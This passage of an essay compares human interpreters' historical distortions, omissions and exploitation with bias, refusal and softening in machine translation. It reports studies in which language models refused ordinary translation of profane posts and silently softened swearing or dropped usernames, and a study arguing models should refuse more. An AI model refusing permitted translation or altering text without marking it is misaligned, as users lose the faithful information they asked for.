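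A reader who sees only one translation will rarely notice a slant. Lewis found one by comparing two translations of the same Arabic broadcasts. In the Levantine Heritage interview, he recalls that the British and American governments each employed Arab translators to report on the broadcasts. Those working for Britain toned down or omitted anti-British remarks but kept the anti-American ones, and those working for the United States did the reverse. In *The Effects of Politics and Ideology on the Translation*, a study of political newspaper articles, Bánhegyi (2025) similarly concluded that translators mainly tried to satisfy their clients and reproduced political bias uncritically.

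Researchers can check software for a slant by counting. Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, tested whether a text takes the same side of an issue before and after translation. One of their tools was McNemar's test, an old statistical method that ignores the texts whose stance stayed the same and compares the two kinds of change. If b texts switch from support to opposition and c texts switch from opposition to support, the test statistic is

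(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose a program translates 1,000 posts and changes the stance of 80. If 40 switch each way, the statistic is 0 and the program shows no slant. If 60 switch to opposition and 20 to support, the statistic is (60 − 20)² / 80 = 20. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20, so the program in the second case almost certainly has a slant, although its error rate is the same as in the first.

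Shafiabadi and Yvon tested twelve multilingual models, and none reliably preserved stance in every language direction. This result is worrying, but the standard is demanding, because a model could fail by shifting opinions in just one direction, such as from French into English. In an earlier study, *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023) tested whether three open models made texts in five languages sound more positive or negative. They found shifts, but none consistent enough to call a bias.

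### Whose speeches software translates best

The largest political test used speeches from the European Parliament. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) took 23,386 sentences from 2011, each available in 21 languages. They had five language models translate the sentences in all 420 possible directions and used automatic measures to compare the results with the official versions.

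Scores for different language pairs are hard to compare, so the researchers used a Borda count. For each pair, they ranked the eight political groups by translation quality and gave the worst-translated group 0 points and the best 7. They averaged each group's points over all 420 pairs. With a perfectly fair model, every group would average 3.5.

These are the results for the biggest model, Llama-3.1-70B. The Borda counts are based on COMET scores, which a trained model computes from the original, the translation and the official version. The last column gives BLEU scores for translations into English, which measure overlapping wording on a 100-point scale.

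| Political group | Average Borda points (0–7) | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 0.34 | 39.76 |
| Centre-left | 5.47 | 41.59 |
| Greens and regionalists | 1.06 | 39.90 |
| Liberals | 5.16 | 41.12 |
| Centre-right | 5.81 | 41.31 |
| Conservatives | 4.32 | 40.07 |
| Eurosceptic right | 3.44 | 41.54 |
| Members without a group | 2.40 | 39.78 |

The large centre-left and centre-right groups did well, and the radical left came last or nearly last almost everywhere. The other four models gave similar rankings. Results did not steadily improve or worsen from left to right.

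The Borda count exaggerates the gap because it gives a group that is always slightly behind as few points as one that is always far behind. Averaged over all 21 target languages, the centre-right scored only about 1.3 BLEU points higher than the radical left. The original language mattered much more. The same model scored 50.1 when translating from English into Spanish and 30.7 when translating from Lithuanian into Spanish. A radical-left member speaking English would therefore usually get a better translation than a centre-right member speaking Lithuanian.

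Some topics are harder to translate, which explains part of the gap between the groups. But when the researchers controlled for topic, using the parliamentary committee responsible for each debate, the speaker's group still had a separate effect in most language pairs. Lerner and Yvon's later paper, *Sur l'équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, points to the text that models learn from. The groups whose speeches were least probable under a model before its final training also tended to get the worst translations after it. The rank correlations with the COMET results ran from −0.64 to −0.95. Mainstream speeches may resemble more of the training text.

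These errors count as distortion only if they push the message in one direction, which the study did not test. If the errors have no consistent direction, a radical speaker's listeners understand her less well, but she sounds no more or less radical overall than she is. That is still unfair to her, and could lose her votes in a debate, because her words are mistranslated more often than other speakers' are.

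The models were also small, with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because the researchers could not afford to run larger ones. Llama's political ranking hardly changed between 8 and 70 billion parameters, even though its translations improved. The same may not be true of the much larger models that people use in late 2026.

### "Terrorist" or "militant"

A test of loaded words gives more direct evidence of distortion. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) examined how three models translated controversial texts between Hebrew and English, including terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for most of the West Bank. ChatGPT-4 moved texts to the political left when translating into English and to the right when translating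 into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the originals.

ChatGPT-4 seems to drift towards the wording that readers of the target language usually see. A fixed political opinion would presumably have pushed translations in both directions towards that opinion. International English-language news often has "militant" and "West Bank" where Israeli writers have "terrorist" and "Judea and Samaria". If this is the cause, the effect resembles that of Murad's translators, who gave the queen the sort of letter a queen expected. Each audience reads something that sounds normal and underestimates how differently the other side talks.

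Greater knowledge of the audience's culture may make a model's translations less faithful. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) examined whether texts stayed in the same category after translation. It found that machine translation moved some culturally sensitive texts into a different category, and that the cultural knowledge of large language models could make the problem worse.

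The GDELT Project's *When machine translation begins to encode values* describes more drastic changes. Some language models turned Kremlin statements into praise for the Ukrainian government, and others added explanations without marking them as additions. The paper gives examples but no count, so it shows that such rewriting is possible but not how common it is. The three models in the Hebrew study are also well out of date, and newer ones may behave differently.

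Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, found a slant that is easy to mistake for a translation error. He gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civic groups set "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. He asked for a translation and then a political analysis, writing only in Russian in one conversation and only in Ukrainian in another. The Russian analysis called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision". The Ukrainian analysis called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" that was restraining power from below.

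Smirnov compared the analyses, not the translations, though later researchers have cited his experiment as evidence that translation into the two languages differs politically. The two analyses also agreed on the basic facts. He ran only one conversation in each language, and chatbots give different answers to the same question, so chance may explain some of the difference. The experiment still matters to anyone who relies on an AI interpreter, because people who receive a puzzling translation naturally ask the same system what it means, and its explanation can mislead them even when the translation is faithful.

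### A recipe for "the enemy"

In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) looked at what models do when a request leaves out something politically sensitive. They asked eight models to translate a recipe for "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour" without naming the target language. They wrote the requests in 17 languages, but the recipes were always in English and were for either a national dish, such as Ukrainian borscht, or plain pancakes.

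The models often picked a language where a careful human would have asked which one was meant. Russian was the most common choice apart from English. All eight models chose Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, and Arabic for requests in Hebrew. Clarifying questions were most common from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outright refusals were rare.

Some of these guesses are reasonable. A Ukrainian who writes "the aggressor" in 2026 almost certainly means Russia, and a model can infer that without endorsing the label. Others are odd, such as choosing Russian for an Armenian's "enemy" when Armenia's recent wars were with Azerbaijan. The share of Russian also rose when the recipe was for pancakes, which don't point to any one country. This looks more like choosing the most common association than working out which conflict the user means.

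The researchers warn against inferring intent. Their 15,680 responses came from only 1,568 different combinations of request and model, each repeated ten times. The repeats add little evidence because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical. The study does not show that any model changed the recipe in a hostile way, and few people ask for a translation into the language of "the enemy".

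This experiment shows that a model may settle a political question without telling the user that the question exists. A Georgian would at least notice that the recipe was in Russian. In a live conversation, a user who cannot read the target language would have no such clue if the model made a similar guess about a disputed town or an ethnic group.

### The islands in the subtitles

On 10 February 2025, NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, carried an English report on China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. The report mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims under the name Diaoyu. The automatic Chinese subtitles used the Chinese name. According to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), an employee noticed the phrases "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands".

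Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) explains that the system made English subtitles from the audio and then passed them to Google's translation software. "Diaoyu" is the usual name for the islands in Chinese writing, so the software probably produced it for the same reason it would turn "Germany" into *Deguo*. This could happen without anyone at Google taking a position on the islands. The first phrase even uses China's name for them while placing them in a Japanese prefecture, which no Chinese official would do.

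Viewers would have known which islands the report meant, but those who read only the subtitles could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that Japan's public broadcaster had adopted China's name for them. The change counts as distortion because it would also tend to recur whenever the islands came up.

NHK ended the service, which it had offered since 2020. OECD's *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error* (2025) records that NHK considered developing its own system. The broadcaster had reason to be sensitive because, in August 2024, a man reading the Chinese news on its radio service left his script for about 20 seconds to declare the islands Chinese territory. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan NHK Executive Team Returns Salaries After Broadcast Error* reports that four senior executives gave up part of their pay and another resigned.

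The announcer's outburst went far beyond bad translation, and NHK's chairman called it a "hijacking" of the broadcast. But it was easier to catch than the subtitles, which looked like ordinary Chinese, because any Chinese speaker listening would have heard it.

### When the speaker was vague on purpose

NHK's report used a definite name, and the software changed it. An interpreter has a harder problem when the speaker is deliberately ambiguous and the other language has no equally ambiguous expression.

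In 1967, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 242 after the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The English text calls for "withdrawal of Israeli armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "the" before "territories". Lewis notes that readers have usually taken this to mean some but not necessarily all of the territories. Arab governments have read it as meaning all of them, citing the preamble, which rejects the acquisition of territory by war. The vague wording allowed countries that disagreed to vote for the same resolution.

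The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which most naturally means "from the occupied territories". The translators could have written *de territoires occupés*, which is also grammatical and closer to the English, although Lewis says that French grammar requires the article. Russian has no articles, so the Russian version fits either reading. That is faithful to the English in one way, but Russian readers won't notice a missing article and may not realise that the meaning is disputed. Lewis adds that the Arabic version, which was not official at the time, included the article for both political and stylistic reasons.

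Ordinary conversations raise the same problem. Suppose the seller tells an Indonesian buyer, "We'll cover the extra shipping." He may mean his company, or he may hope the two of them will share the cost but prefer not to say so yet. The Indonesian word for "we" is *kami* if it excludes the listener and *kita* if it includes her. Depending on which word the translation uses, the buyer will hear either a promise to pay or a request to contribute.

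A human interpreter could ask the seller which he means, but that would force the seller to decide, and he may have had good reasons for putting it off. A skilled interpreter might avoid the pronoun and use an Indonesian construction that means "the extra shipping will be covered". An AI interpreter could do this too if it detected that the vagueness mattered. Otherwise it will pick one of the two words, and the buyer will hear a commitment that the seller never made.

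Xiao and Calvo (2026), in *AI as Relational Translator*, call the danger of making a message too explicit "over-translation". For the East Asian migrants they discuss, "I'm fine" may be a way to avoid burdening other people. A system that announces that the speaker is really unhappy may be right and still do damage. Xiao and Calvo propose that software present such readings as guesses for users to confirm. This is a sensible rule for a private assistant, although they have not yet tested it. In a negotiation, asking the speaker to confirm a guess in front of the other side would destroy the vagueness he wanted.

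A patient translator can often find a neutral translation, as with the shipping costs, but sometimes every available word favours one side. Even using both "Senkaku" and "Diaoyu" suggests that ownership of the islands is disputed, which Japan's government denies. *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues) argues that translation always involves value judgements of this kind, and presents a dataset for examining which ones language models make by default.

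NHK's report used the name "Senkaku", which can also be written in Chinese, so the subtitles did not need a neutral name. Chinese viewers might have found "Senkaku" provocative, but they would have known which name the broadcaster had used.

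## Filtering: when part of the message never arrives

NHK's staff caught the subtitle error because "Diaoyu" appeared on the screen. If the software had instead dropped the sentence about the islands, there would have been no phrase to object to, and viewers would have assumed the report was complete.

Later events can also reveal that a statement was changed. A buyer who hears "May" instead of "March" will be surprised when the goods arrive two months early, and she may ask what went wrong. If the interpreter leaves a statement out entirely, she has no false belief for events to correct, and she doesn't know there is anything to ask about. The exception is an omission that changes the meaning of what remains, like the seller's missing "if", which was discovered when the goods failed to arrive.

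### What the listener can notice

Suppose the seller says: "I can deliver by March if you pay half now. Your last payment was disgracefully late, and my partner wants to stop selling to you." An interpreter who is reluctant to pass on the second sentence has several options. The table runs from the easiest to notice to the hardest:

| What the interpreter does | What the buyer hears | What she can notice |
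|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly | "I can deliver by March if you pay half now. He said something else that I would rather not translate." | Something is missing, and she knows where. |
| Summarises | "In short, he can deliver by March for half now, and he has some complaints about the last order." | Details are missing, but she can ask for them. |
| Omits silently | "I can deliver by March if you pay half now." | The seller spoke for longer than the interpreter did. |
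| Tones down | "I can deliver by March if you pay half now. Your last payment was a little late, and my partner has some concerns." | The seller's voice may sound angrier than the words. |

A summary is easy to notice only if the interpreter says it is one. Toning down is the hardest to notice because the translation is about as long as the original and covers every topic. Dragomans relied on this when they turned ambassadors' threats into pleas. When the exchange is in writing, the buyer also can't hear the anger in the other person's voice.

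The options hardest to notice are not always the most harmful. From the toned-down version, the buyer at least learns that there is a problem with her payments, and she might ask about it. If the translation silently leaves the problem out, she may pay late again and lose her supplier.

### News for the shogun

From 1641, Japan's military government, the shogunate in Edo (now Tokyo), kept the merchants of the Dutch East India Company on a small artificial island at Nagasaki. They were the only Europeans it allowed to trade with Japan, and in return it expected foreign news. According to Matsukata's *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism*, when the Dutch ships arrived, Japanese interpreters interviewed the head of the trading post and wrote a report in Japanese, called a *fūsetsugaki* ("report of rumours"). The Dutchman signed it, and the Nagasaki magistrate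 forwarded it to Edo. Heads of the post normally changed every year, so probably few of them could read the reports they signed.

The interpreters inherited their jobs. In *What's in a word?*, McOmie (2022) counts over a hundred of them in about twenty families and argues that they could influence their superiors' decisions by controlling what they translated and how.

In 1758, the head of the post, Herbert Vermeulen, explained that fighting between the English and the Bengalis had kept the Company from buying silk. This was a convenient excuse, since the Company made no profit on Bengal silk and wanted to stop importing it. His listeners in Nagasaki concluded from this that Bengal was suffering because it had let in too many European nations, and that Japan was wise to admit only the Dutch.

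That year's report to Edo did not mention Bengal. The 1760 report described a conflict that was causing shortages, and the 1766 report said that the English had won and gained land. Matsukata thinks the officials in Nagasaki considered the news unimportant. By leaving it out, they deprived the shogunate of perhaps its first chance to learn that Europeans were conquering parts of Asia. She does not say which officials were responsible. The interpreters wrote the report, but the magistrate may have told them what to include. Readers in Edo could not tell from a report whether news of a war had been left out.

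Japanese officials did sometimes discover an omission. In 1683, the magistrate heard from the crews of Siamese ships that Chinese troops had taken control of Cambodia. He was angry that the Dutch had not told him, and from the next year the Dutch were more diligent about reporting news from the region. He discovered the omission only because he had a separate source, with its own interpreters. By the middle of the eighteenth century, few ships from Southeast Asia came to Nagasaki, and officials in Edo had nothing to compare the Dutch news with.

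The Dutch filtered the news too. Their first report of the French Revolution reached Edo in 1794, five years after it began. They later hid the French takeover of their own country, claiming that Napoleon's brother had joined the Dutch royal family by adoption. So even an official in Edo who suspected that something was missing from a report could not have known whether the Dutch, the interpreters or the magistrate had left it out.

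### Complaining about the interpreters, through the interpreters

Dutch complaints had to go up the same chain. Tanaka-Van Daalen, in *Communicating with the Japanese under Sakoku*, writes that the interpreters usually diluted Dutch requests before passing them on. In 1672, the head of the post was unhappy with their translations but did not file a complaint, because it "would have to be translated by the very culprits".

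Three years later, the Company's governor-general in Batavia (now Jakarta) tried to bypass the interpreters. He had his letter to the magistrate translated into Japanese in Batavia and sent it in triplicate in case the interpreters hid the original. The translator was probably Oharu, a woman Japan had expelled in 1639. The translation was in a style typical of letters between women, and the magistrate was rumoured to have needed help to understand it.

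In response to the letter, the magistrate agreed that the Dutch could bring or train their own Japanese speaker. But when the interpreters translated his announcement into Dutch, they seem to have added a passage defending themselves. Earlier, the magistrate had asked whether any of the Dutchmen spoke Japanese. The head of the post replied that none did, because Japan had deported everyone who could. He noted in his diary that he was not sure the interpreters had translated the part about the deportations.

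In 1682, another head of the post was due to give a speech in Edo. This time someone told him that parts of it could not be translated into Japanese "because time did not permit". This was probably an excuse, but he at least knew that his criticisms had not been conveyed, and the Company sent another letter the following year.

The interpreters had some reason to dilute complaints, since many of them depended on Dutch trade for their living and a blunt demand could have put that trade at risk. In 1642, the Dutch planned to ask for freedom of worship in a letter to the Japanese government, which had expelled the Portuguese for fear of Christianity. The interpreters and a Nagasaki official talked them out of delivering it. This was probably good advice, and because they gave it openly, the Dutch could decide for themselves.

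Secret filtering can also protect the speaker. In 1848, a magistrate questioned Ranald MacDonald, an American adventurer who had entered Japan illegally, about his religion. MacDonald began to recite the Apostles' Creed. When he reached the Virgin Mary, the interpreter, Moriyama Einosuke, whispered "That will do!" and gave the magistrate a different answer. According to the Japanese record, MacDonald had said that there was no god or Buddha and that he worshipped heaven to gain understanding.

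McOmie believes a faithful translation would have led to much stricter confinement. MacDonald noticed that he heard neither "Christ" nor "Virgin Mary" in the Japanese, and he later called Moriyama a friend for it. Moriyama may also have wanted to keep MacDonald available as an English teacher. This went beyond filtering, because Moriyama both suppressed an answer and invented one, deceiving the magistrate about exactly what the magistrate had asked. Still, given how harshly Japan treated Christians, it is hard to wish he had translated the creed.

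### Saving the doctor's time

When hospital interpreters leave things out, it is usually because the doctor is in a hurry. Davidson (2000), in *The interpreter as institutional gatekeeper*, analysed medical interviews in which interpreters worked between Spanish-speaking patients and English-speaking doctors. He found that the interpreters mainly tried to keep the interview "on track" and the doctor on schedule, often at the expense of what the patient wanted to say, and did not act as advocates for the patients.

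Suppose a doctor asks a patient about her knee. She says that it hurts on the stairs, that her sister had the same trouble, and that last week she felt dizzy on the way up and had to sit down. The interpreter says, "It hurts when she climbs stairs." This answers the question and saves half a minute, but it leaves out the dizziness, which might matter more than the knee. Interpreters who shorten answers this way are deciding what is medically important, usually without medical training.

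Doctors who share a language with their patients also cut them off, but a doctor who interrupts has heard the beginning of the story and can return to it. When an interpreter leaves the story out, the doctor does not know that the patient told one. If the patient tries again, the interpreter may well consider it irrelevant again, and the doctor may conclude that the patient has little to say.

It is hard to say how much patients lose to deliberate screening, because the omissions counted in the Massachusetts emergency departments also include words that the interpreter forgot or did not hear. Most of the problem would be easy to fix. The interpreter could ask, "She also mentioned a dizzy spell, do you want to hear about it?", which takes a few seconds and leaves the decision to the doctor.

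### Software that refuses or softens

Chatbot developers train their models to decline some requests, and this can interfere with translation. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) tested three language models on four collections of social media posts and forum messages. The human translators for all four collections were instructed to carry swear words over into the other language.

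Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, sometimes refused to translate posts that it treated as offensive, explicit or hateful. When the researchers simply asked for a translation, it refused at most 3% of requests, in a collection of French posts called PFSMB. They then added each collection's translation guidelines to the request, and refusals rose:

| Collection | Content | Highest refusal rate with guidelines |
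|---|---|---|
| PFSMB | French social media posts | 8% |
| MMTC | French posts, many from Twitter | 8% |
| FooTweets | English tweets about the 2014 World Cup | 4% or less |
| RoCS-MT | English posts, with explicit content already removed | 4% or less |

Nishimwe and colleagues think the cause was the instruction to preserve profanity, which all the guidelines contained. A model with safety training may treat "translate this and keep the swear words" as a request to produce offensive text. This is plausible and fits the lower rates on the milder collections, but the guidelines had twelve instructions, and the researchers did not test this one on its own. Some refusals were also unrelated to offence, such as Llama's failures to translate very short texts like a lone hashtag.

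Another small model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, tended to soften swearing without telling the user. A French speaker complained of a *réveil casse-couilles*, roughly "a pain in the balls of a wake-up", and Gemma translated it as "a rough awakening". When instructed to keep profanity, it wrote "a shitty wake-up", but such instructions sometimes led it to add swear words that were not in the original. Gemma also silently dropped the usernames at the start of many tweets, so a reader could not tell whom the writer was addressing.

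Automatic scores can miss this kind of softening. On COMET, the measure behind the European Parliament rankings, the "rough" translation scored 72.70 out of 100 and the "shitty" one 73.02. The researchers set the score to zero whenever a model produced nothing. A developer tuning a model for a higher score would therefore have a strong reason to eliminate refusals but, in a case like this, almost no reason to eliminate softening.

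These models were small and already old when the researchers tested them, so their rates are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. The third model, Tower, is based on an earlier Llama but did not refuse in this way, so even related models can differ.

Programs built only to translate are less likely than language models to refuse. A team at Nvidia needed Hindi versions of English training data, about 5% of which was unsafe material that would teach a new model which requests to decline. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models often refuse to translate such text, whereas Google's cloud translation service typically translates it. The team therefore sent all the unsafe material to Google.

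In live speech, a filter can remove words before translation begins. Microsoft's speech recognition replaces swear words with asterisks unless the developer changes the setting. A translation program that receives only the asterisks has to guess the word or leave it out. Software also drops a lot of speech by accident, and the listener cannot tell whether a gap was deliberate.

### Should a translator ever withhold anything?

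Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, argue that models withhold too little. They used a model without safety training to write 1,357 harmful passages on subjects such as violence, hatred and self-harm. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to perform ordinary tasks on the passages, such as translating, summarising or explaining them. Translation produced harmful output for 51% of the passages on average, more than any of the other eight tasks.

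They argue that a translation gives harmful material a new audience. A French translation of an English guide to bullying, for example, could help bullies in France. They point out that an international translators' association requires members, in its code of ethics, to refuse material that could harm the public. They also cite the American Tarek Mehanna, whose conviction for supporting al-Qaeda involved translating its propaganda. His case is weaker evidence than it sounds, because prosecutors also relied on his trip to Yemen to seek terrorist training.

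The remaining 49% of passages may include refusals, softened translations and harmful translations that the automatic classifier missed, so 49% is not the refusal rate. The test also counts every faithful translation of a harmful passage as a failure, so a court interpreter who translated each threat correctly would get the worst possible score.

Courts need threats translated word for word, and so do the people who receive them. Suppose a woman's former husband writes to her, in a language she can't read, "I know where your sister lives and I will burn the house down." If the software produces "I am very angry with you and your sister", she may not call the police. Nishimwe and colleagues give the example of someone who jokes about the only reason he hasn't killed himself after a boring game. A censoring translation changes "killed" to "harmed". This hardly matters in a tweet, but a doctor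 in a psychiatric emergency needs the exact words, because "I want to kill myself" and "I want to harm myself" can lead to different decisions.

Much of the disagreement about refusing to translate comes from treating a private conversation like a published document. In a conversation, the listener is the person the words were meant for, and withholding them leaves her worse informed about her own affairs. Someone who translates a bomb manual for publication gives strangers an ability they did not have. The case for refusing is strong for the manual but weak for a conversation, unless the conversation also teaches someone to make a bomb.

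Software often cannot distinguish harmful translation requests from legitimate ones. One test request, "Translate the given context to traditional Chinese", could come from a propagandist or from a prosecutor preparing evidence. The subject of the text is not a reliable guide either. Across all nine tasks, the models were most likely to produce harmful output from passages of graphic violence, but asylum seekers and witnesses to war crimes have to describe such violence, and a translator that blocked it would be useless to them.

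### Marking the gap

As a compromise, the translator can leave out the dangerous passage, mark the gap and describe what kind of thing is missing. This works well for a bomb manual, because a police officer or a worried parent learns nearly everything they need from "two paragraphs of instructions for making explosives, not translated". It would have helped in Edo too, where a note such as "some news of fighting in Bengal, omitted" would have let the shogunate ask for more.

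For the threatened woman, the notice "a threat of violence, not translated" is far better than a softened message, because she knows to get help. But she still doesn't know that the threat is against her sister, who may be at home. A court could send the message to a human translator, which takes time but loses nothing. But the woman may have no one to ask that evening, so the software should give her the full translation, perhaps after a warning.

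Telling the listener that a passage was left out can also do harm when its existence must stay secret. If Moriyama had said, "He added something about his religion that I will not translate", the magistrate would have guessed the rest. Even in the late payment example, a buyer who hears that the interpreter is holding something back may imagine an insult much worse than "disgracefully late".

Marking what was withheld is technically easy for single words. Microsoft's Azure translation service lets developers keep, mark or delete swear words. Longer passages are harder, because the program has to identify what it is withholding and describe it correctly. Llama's refusals did not do this, since they withheld the whole post, including any harmless parts. A model that softens text as it writes, as Gemma did, does not mark the change for the user.

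The speaker needs to see the mark too. Otherwise the seller will think he has warned the buyer about her late payments and will take her silence as indifference. If he knows the warning did not get through, he can put it more politely or find another interpreter. A recording would also let someone recover the missing words later.

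## Exploitation: when the interpreter's position is used for other ends

Moriyama invented an answer for MacDonald mainly to protect him. An interpreter can also speak in someone's name to benefit people outside the conversation. The best-documented case comes from Britain's first embassy to China, in 1793.

Lord Macartney led the embassy. His interpreter was Li Zibiao, a Chinese Catholic priest who had trained for nineteen years at a missionary college in Naples. Macartney spoke to him in Italian, according to Language Log's *The consequences of interpreting*. On 3 October, Macartney sent six written requests to Heshen, the emperor's chief minister. All six were about trade and included access to more ports, a warehouse in Beijing and lower duties.

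The Qianlong emperor refused all of Macartney's requests. In the same edict, he refused to let foreigners preach their religion in China, which Macartney had never asked for. Macartney seems to have forgotten that his interpreter was a priest when he protested to Songyun, the official escorting him south, that the English did not try to spread their religion and that he had not even brought a chaplain.

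### The request that Macartney never made

For two centuries, historians could only guess why the emperor had brought up religion. Macartney blamed Portuguese missionaries in Beijing for turning the court against him. In 1996, the Italian scholar Michele Fatica used church archives to show that Li had made the request. Lawrence Wang-chi Wong (王宏志, 2020) added evidence from British and Chinese records in *「今爾國使臣之意，欲任聽夷人傳教？」*, an article that takes its title from the emperor's complaint.

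The main evidence is two letters that Li wrote in Latin after the embassy had left Beijing. In the first, dated 25 December 1793, he says that the embassy seemed to have little hope, so he asked the emperor to let Chinese Catholics practise their religion in safety. The second, from February 1794, gives his argument that Catholic teaching broke no Chinese law and made people more obedient to the government. A Vatican record from 1795 also mentions the request, but it draws on Li's own report, so it is not independent evidence.

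Li had a reason to exaggerate, because he was writing to churchmen who would have admired the attempt. But the emperor's edict supports his account. It attributes the wish to "your envoy", although Macartney's own letters to Heshen don't mention it, and Li's letters explain how the emperor could have believed it came from Macartney. No record shows who delivered the six requests, but Wong thinks Li probably did and spoke to Heshen then, since Li had run similar errands alone and Heshen had been friendly to him.

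Two later messages also changed on the way:

| Message | What the speaker meant | What the other side received | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The British requests | Six requests about trade | The same six, and toleration for Chinese Catholics | Li |
| The emperor's refusal | Foreigners may not preach their religion, which he took to be Catholicism | The English may not spread their "English religion" | Two French missionaries |
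| Macartney's protest | He had asked for nothing about religion | He had asked only that Westerners living in China could go on practising | Probably Li |

The missionaries, Nicolas Raux and Louis de Poirot, translated the edict into Latin sentence by sentence as an official read from a scrawled draft. Poirot later told Macartney that they had asked the official to change the passage on religion, because they knew the English cared only about trade. He refused, and they did not dare leave the passage out in case the court had someone check their work. But they added some respectful phrases about the English king. Any checker would have been another missionary, who would probably have accepted the added phrases. Wong considers the "English religion" an honest misreading by two Catholics who were thinking of England's break with Rome.

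The third change came to light because two records of the same conversation disagree. In his journal, Macartney denies making any request about religion, but in Songyun's report to the emperor, he admits to one. Songyun had no obvious reason to invent the admission, so Wong concludes that Li did. Li could hardly have translated the denial, because Songyun would then have wondered who had made the request.

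Macartney probably never found out, since he recorded his surprise in both his journal and his report to London. Wong suspects that George Staunton, the embassy's secretary, did learn of it. Staunton's long memoir describes the weather and scenery in detail but skips the dispute over religion. This omission is thin evidence, although Staunton and Li were on very good terms.

### A mediator with a cause of his own

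Li did not do this for money. The embassy had budgeted £150 for him, but the surviving accounts list only £6 for buttons for "Mr. Plumb", the British nickname for him, from the meaning of his surname. His college had agreed to let him travel only as far as Macao. Staunton wrote that Li went on to Beijing on condition that the British did all they could for persecuted Catholics. They did nothing, so Li had a fair complaint.

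It was still exploitation, because the interpreter used the embassy's name for a purpose Macartney had not approved and hid this from Macartney. He also took a serious risk for other people's sake, so exploitation need not be selfish.

It is doubtful that he harmed the embassy, although Wong says the request pushed it further towards failure. The court had already told Macartney that it wanted him to leave, and the emperor was very unlikely to grant the British a warehouse in Beijing even if nobody had mentioned Catholics.

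The historian Henrietta Harrison describes Li more favourably in *A faithful interpreter*. He was the only interpreter in the negotiations, and she presents him as a mediator who went back and forth so that each side could accept the other's position. She considers it an achievement that both sides trusted him and that he survived. She also argues that the interpreter's power as a mediator made his own interests important and his loyalty therefore crucial.

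Harrison's and Wong's accounts are compatible. Macartney was especially grateful to Li for volunteering to negotiate over the court ceremony when nobody else could. By doing such work well, Li earned the trust that let him speak to Heshen alone, a chance that an obviously careless or hostile interpreter would never have had.

### A clause about land

Li made his request aloud, so historians have only his word for what he said. An interpreter who alters a treaty leaves written evidence, but the change can stay in force for decades.

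In October 1860, after British and French troops had reached Beijing, France and China signed a convention. The sixth article of the Chinese text allowed French missionaries to rent and buy land in every province and to build on it as they pleased. The French text contained no such permission. The French negotiator's interpreter, Father Delamarre, added the clause himself, according to the Biographical Dictionary of Chinese Christianity's *Louis-Charles Delamarre* (2001). He belonged to a French missionary society and set off for its mission in Sichuan soon afterwards.

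The clause itself is not in doubt, but the case against Delamarre is weaker than the case against Li. The dictionary entry is short, relies on Paul Cohen's 1963 book *China and Christianity*, and mentions no admission by Delamarre. He had a motive and an opportunity, but anyone else who handled the Chinese draft might have had both.

The change was likely to survive. Macartney would have disowned Li's request, but the French government gained from Delamarre's clause and had little reason to complain. The Chinese officials who signed had read the clause in their own language and presumably thought France had demanded it. A treaty can name one language version as decisive, but a magistrate in Sichuan would have gone by the Chinese. Even foreigners could read the clause without knowing its history. An English version in the 1888 Directory and Chronicle, *Convention of Peace Between France and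 China*, is headed "Translated from the Chinese Text".

### Paying for a good word

Li and Delamarre each served a church, but some interpreters in French West Africa (1895–1958) served whoever could pay them.

A French district officer, the *commandant*, seldom spoke the local languages, and few of the people he governed spoke French. They called his interpreter his "mouth". Garane (2015), in *The Invisibility of the African Interpreter*, explains that the interpreter could be a good or a bad mouth for an African who wanted to tell the commandant something, depending on what that person could pay. The Ivorian novelist Ahmadou Kourouma, who grew up under French rule, recalled that the interpreter was the real chief of a district because nobody else understood the white man.

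An interpreter in this position could charge for a favourable translation and keep the two sides apart. One colonial administrator complained that many interpreters did not want Europeans to meet Africans who might reveal what the interpreters were hiding. The historian Henri Brunschwig concluded that both commandants and chiefs often had to believe whatever the interpreter told them.

The most famous of these men is Wangrin, the subject of a 1973 book by the Malian writer Amadou Hampâté Bâ. In 1914, Wangrin was one of a group of Europeans and Africans who profited from illegally exporting cattle from other Africans' herds. He then manoeuvred to avoid the blame. The publisher classified the book as a novel, although Bâ insisted that it was true and that he had collected the story from Wangrin and people who knew him.

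Another scholar, M'bayo, argues that African colonial interpreters' reputation for dishonesty is "overblown", partly because of this book. Garane defends the book as accurate. Both may be right, because Bâ collected the stories carefully, but the man who told them to him was famous for his cunning and probably embellished them. Colonial administrators also had reasons to blame their interpreters when an investigation failed. The evidence shows that some interpreters sold their influence, but not how many.

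### Malinche and Felipillo

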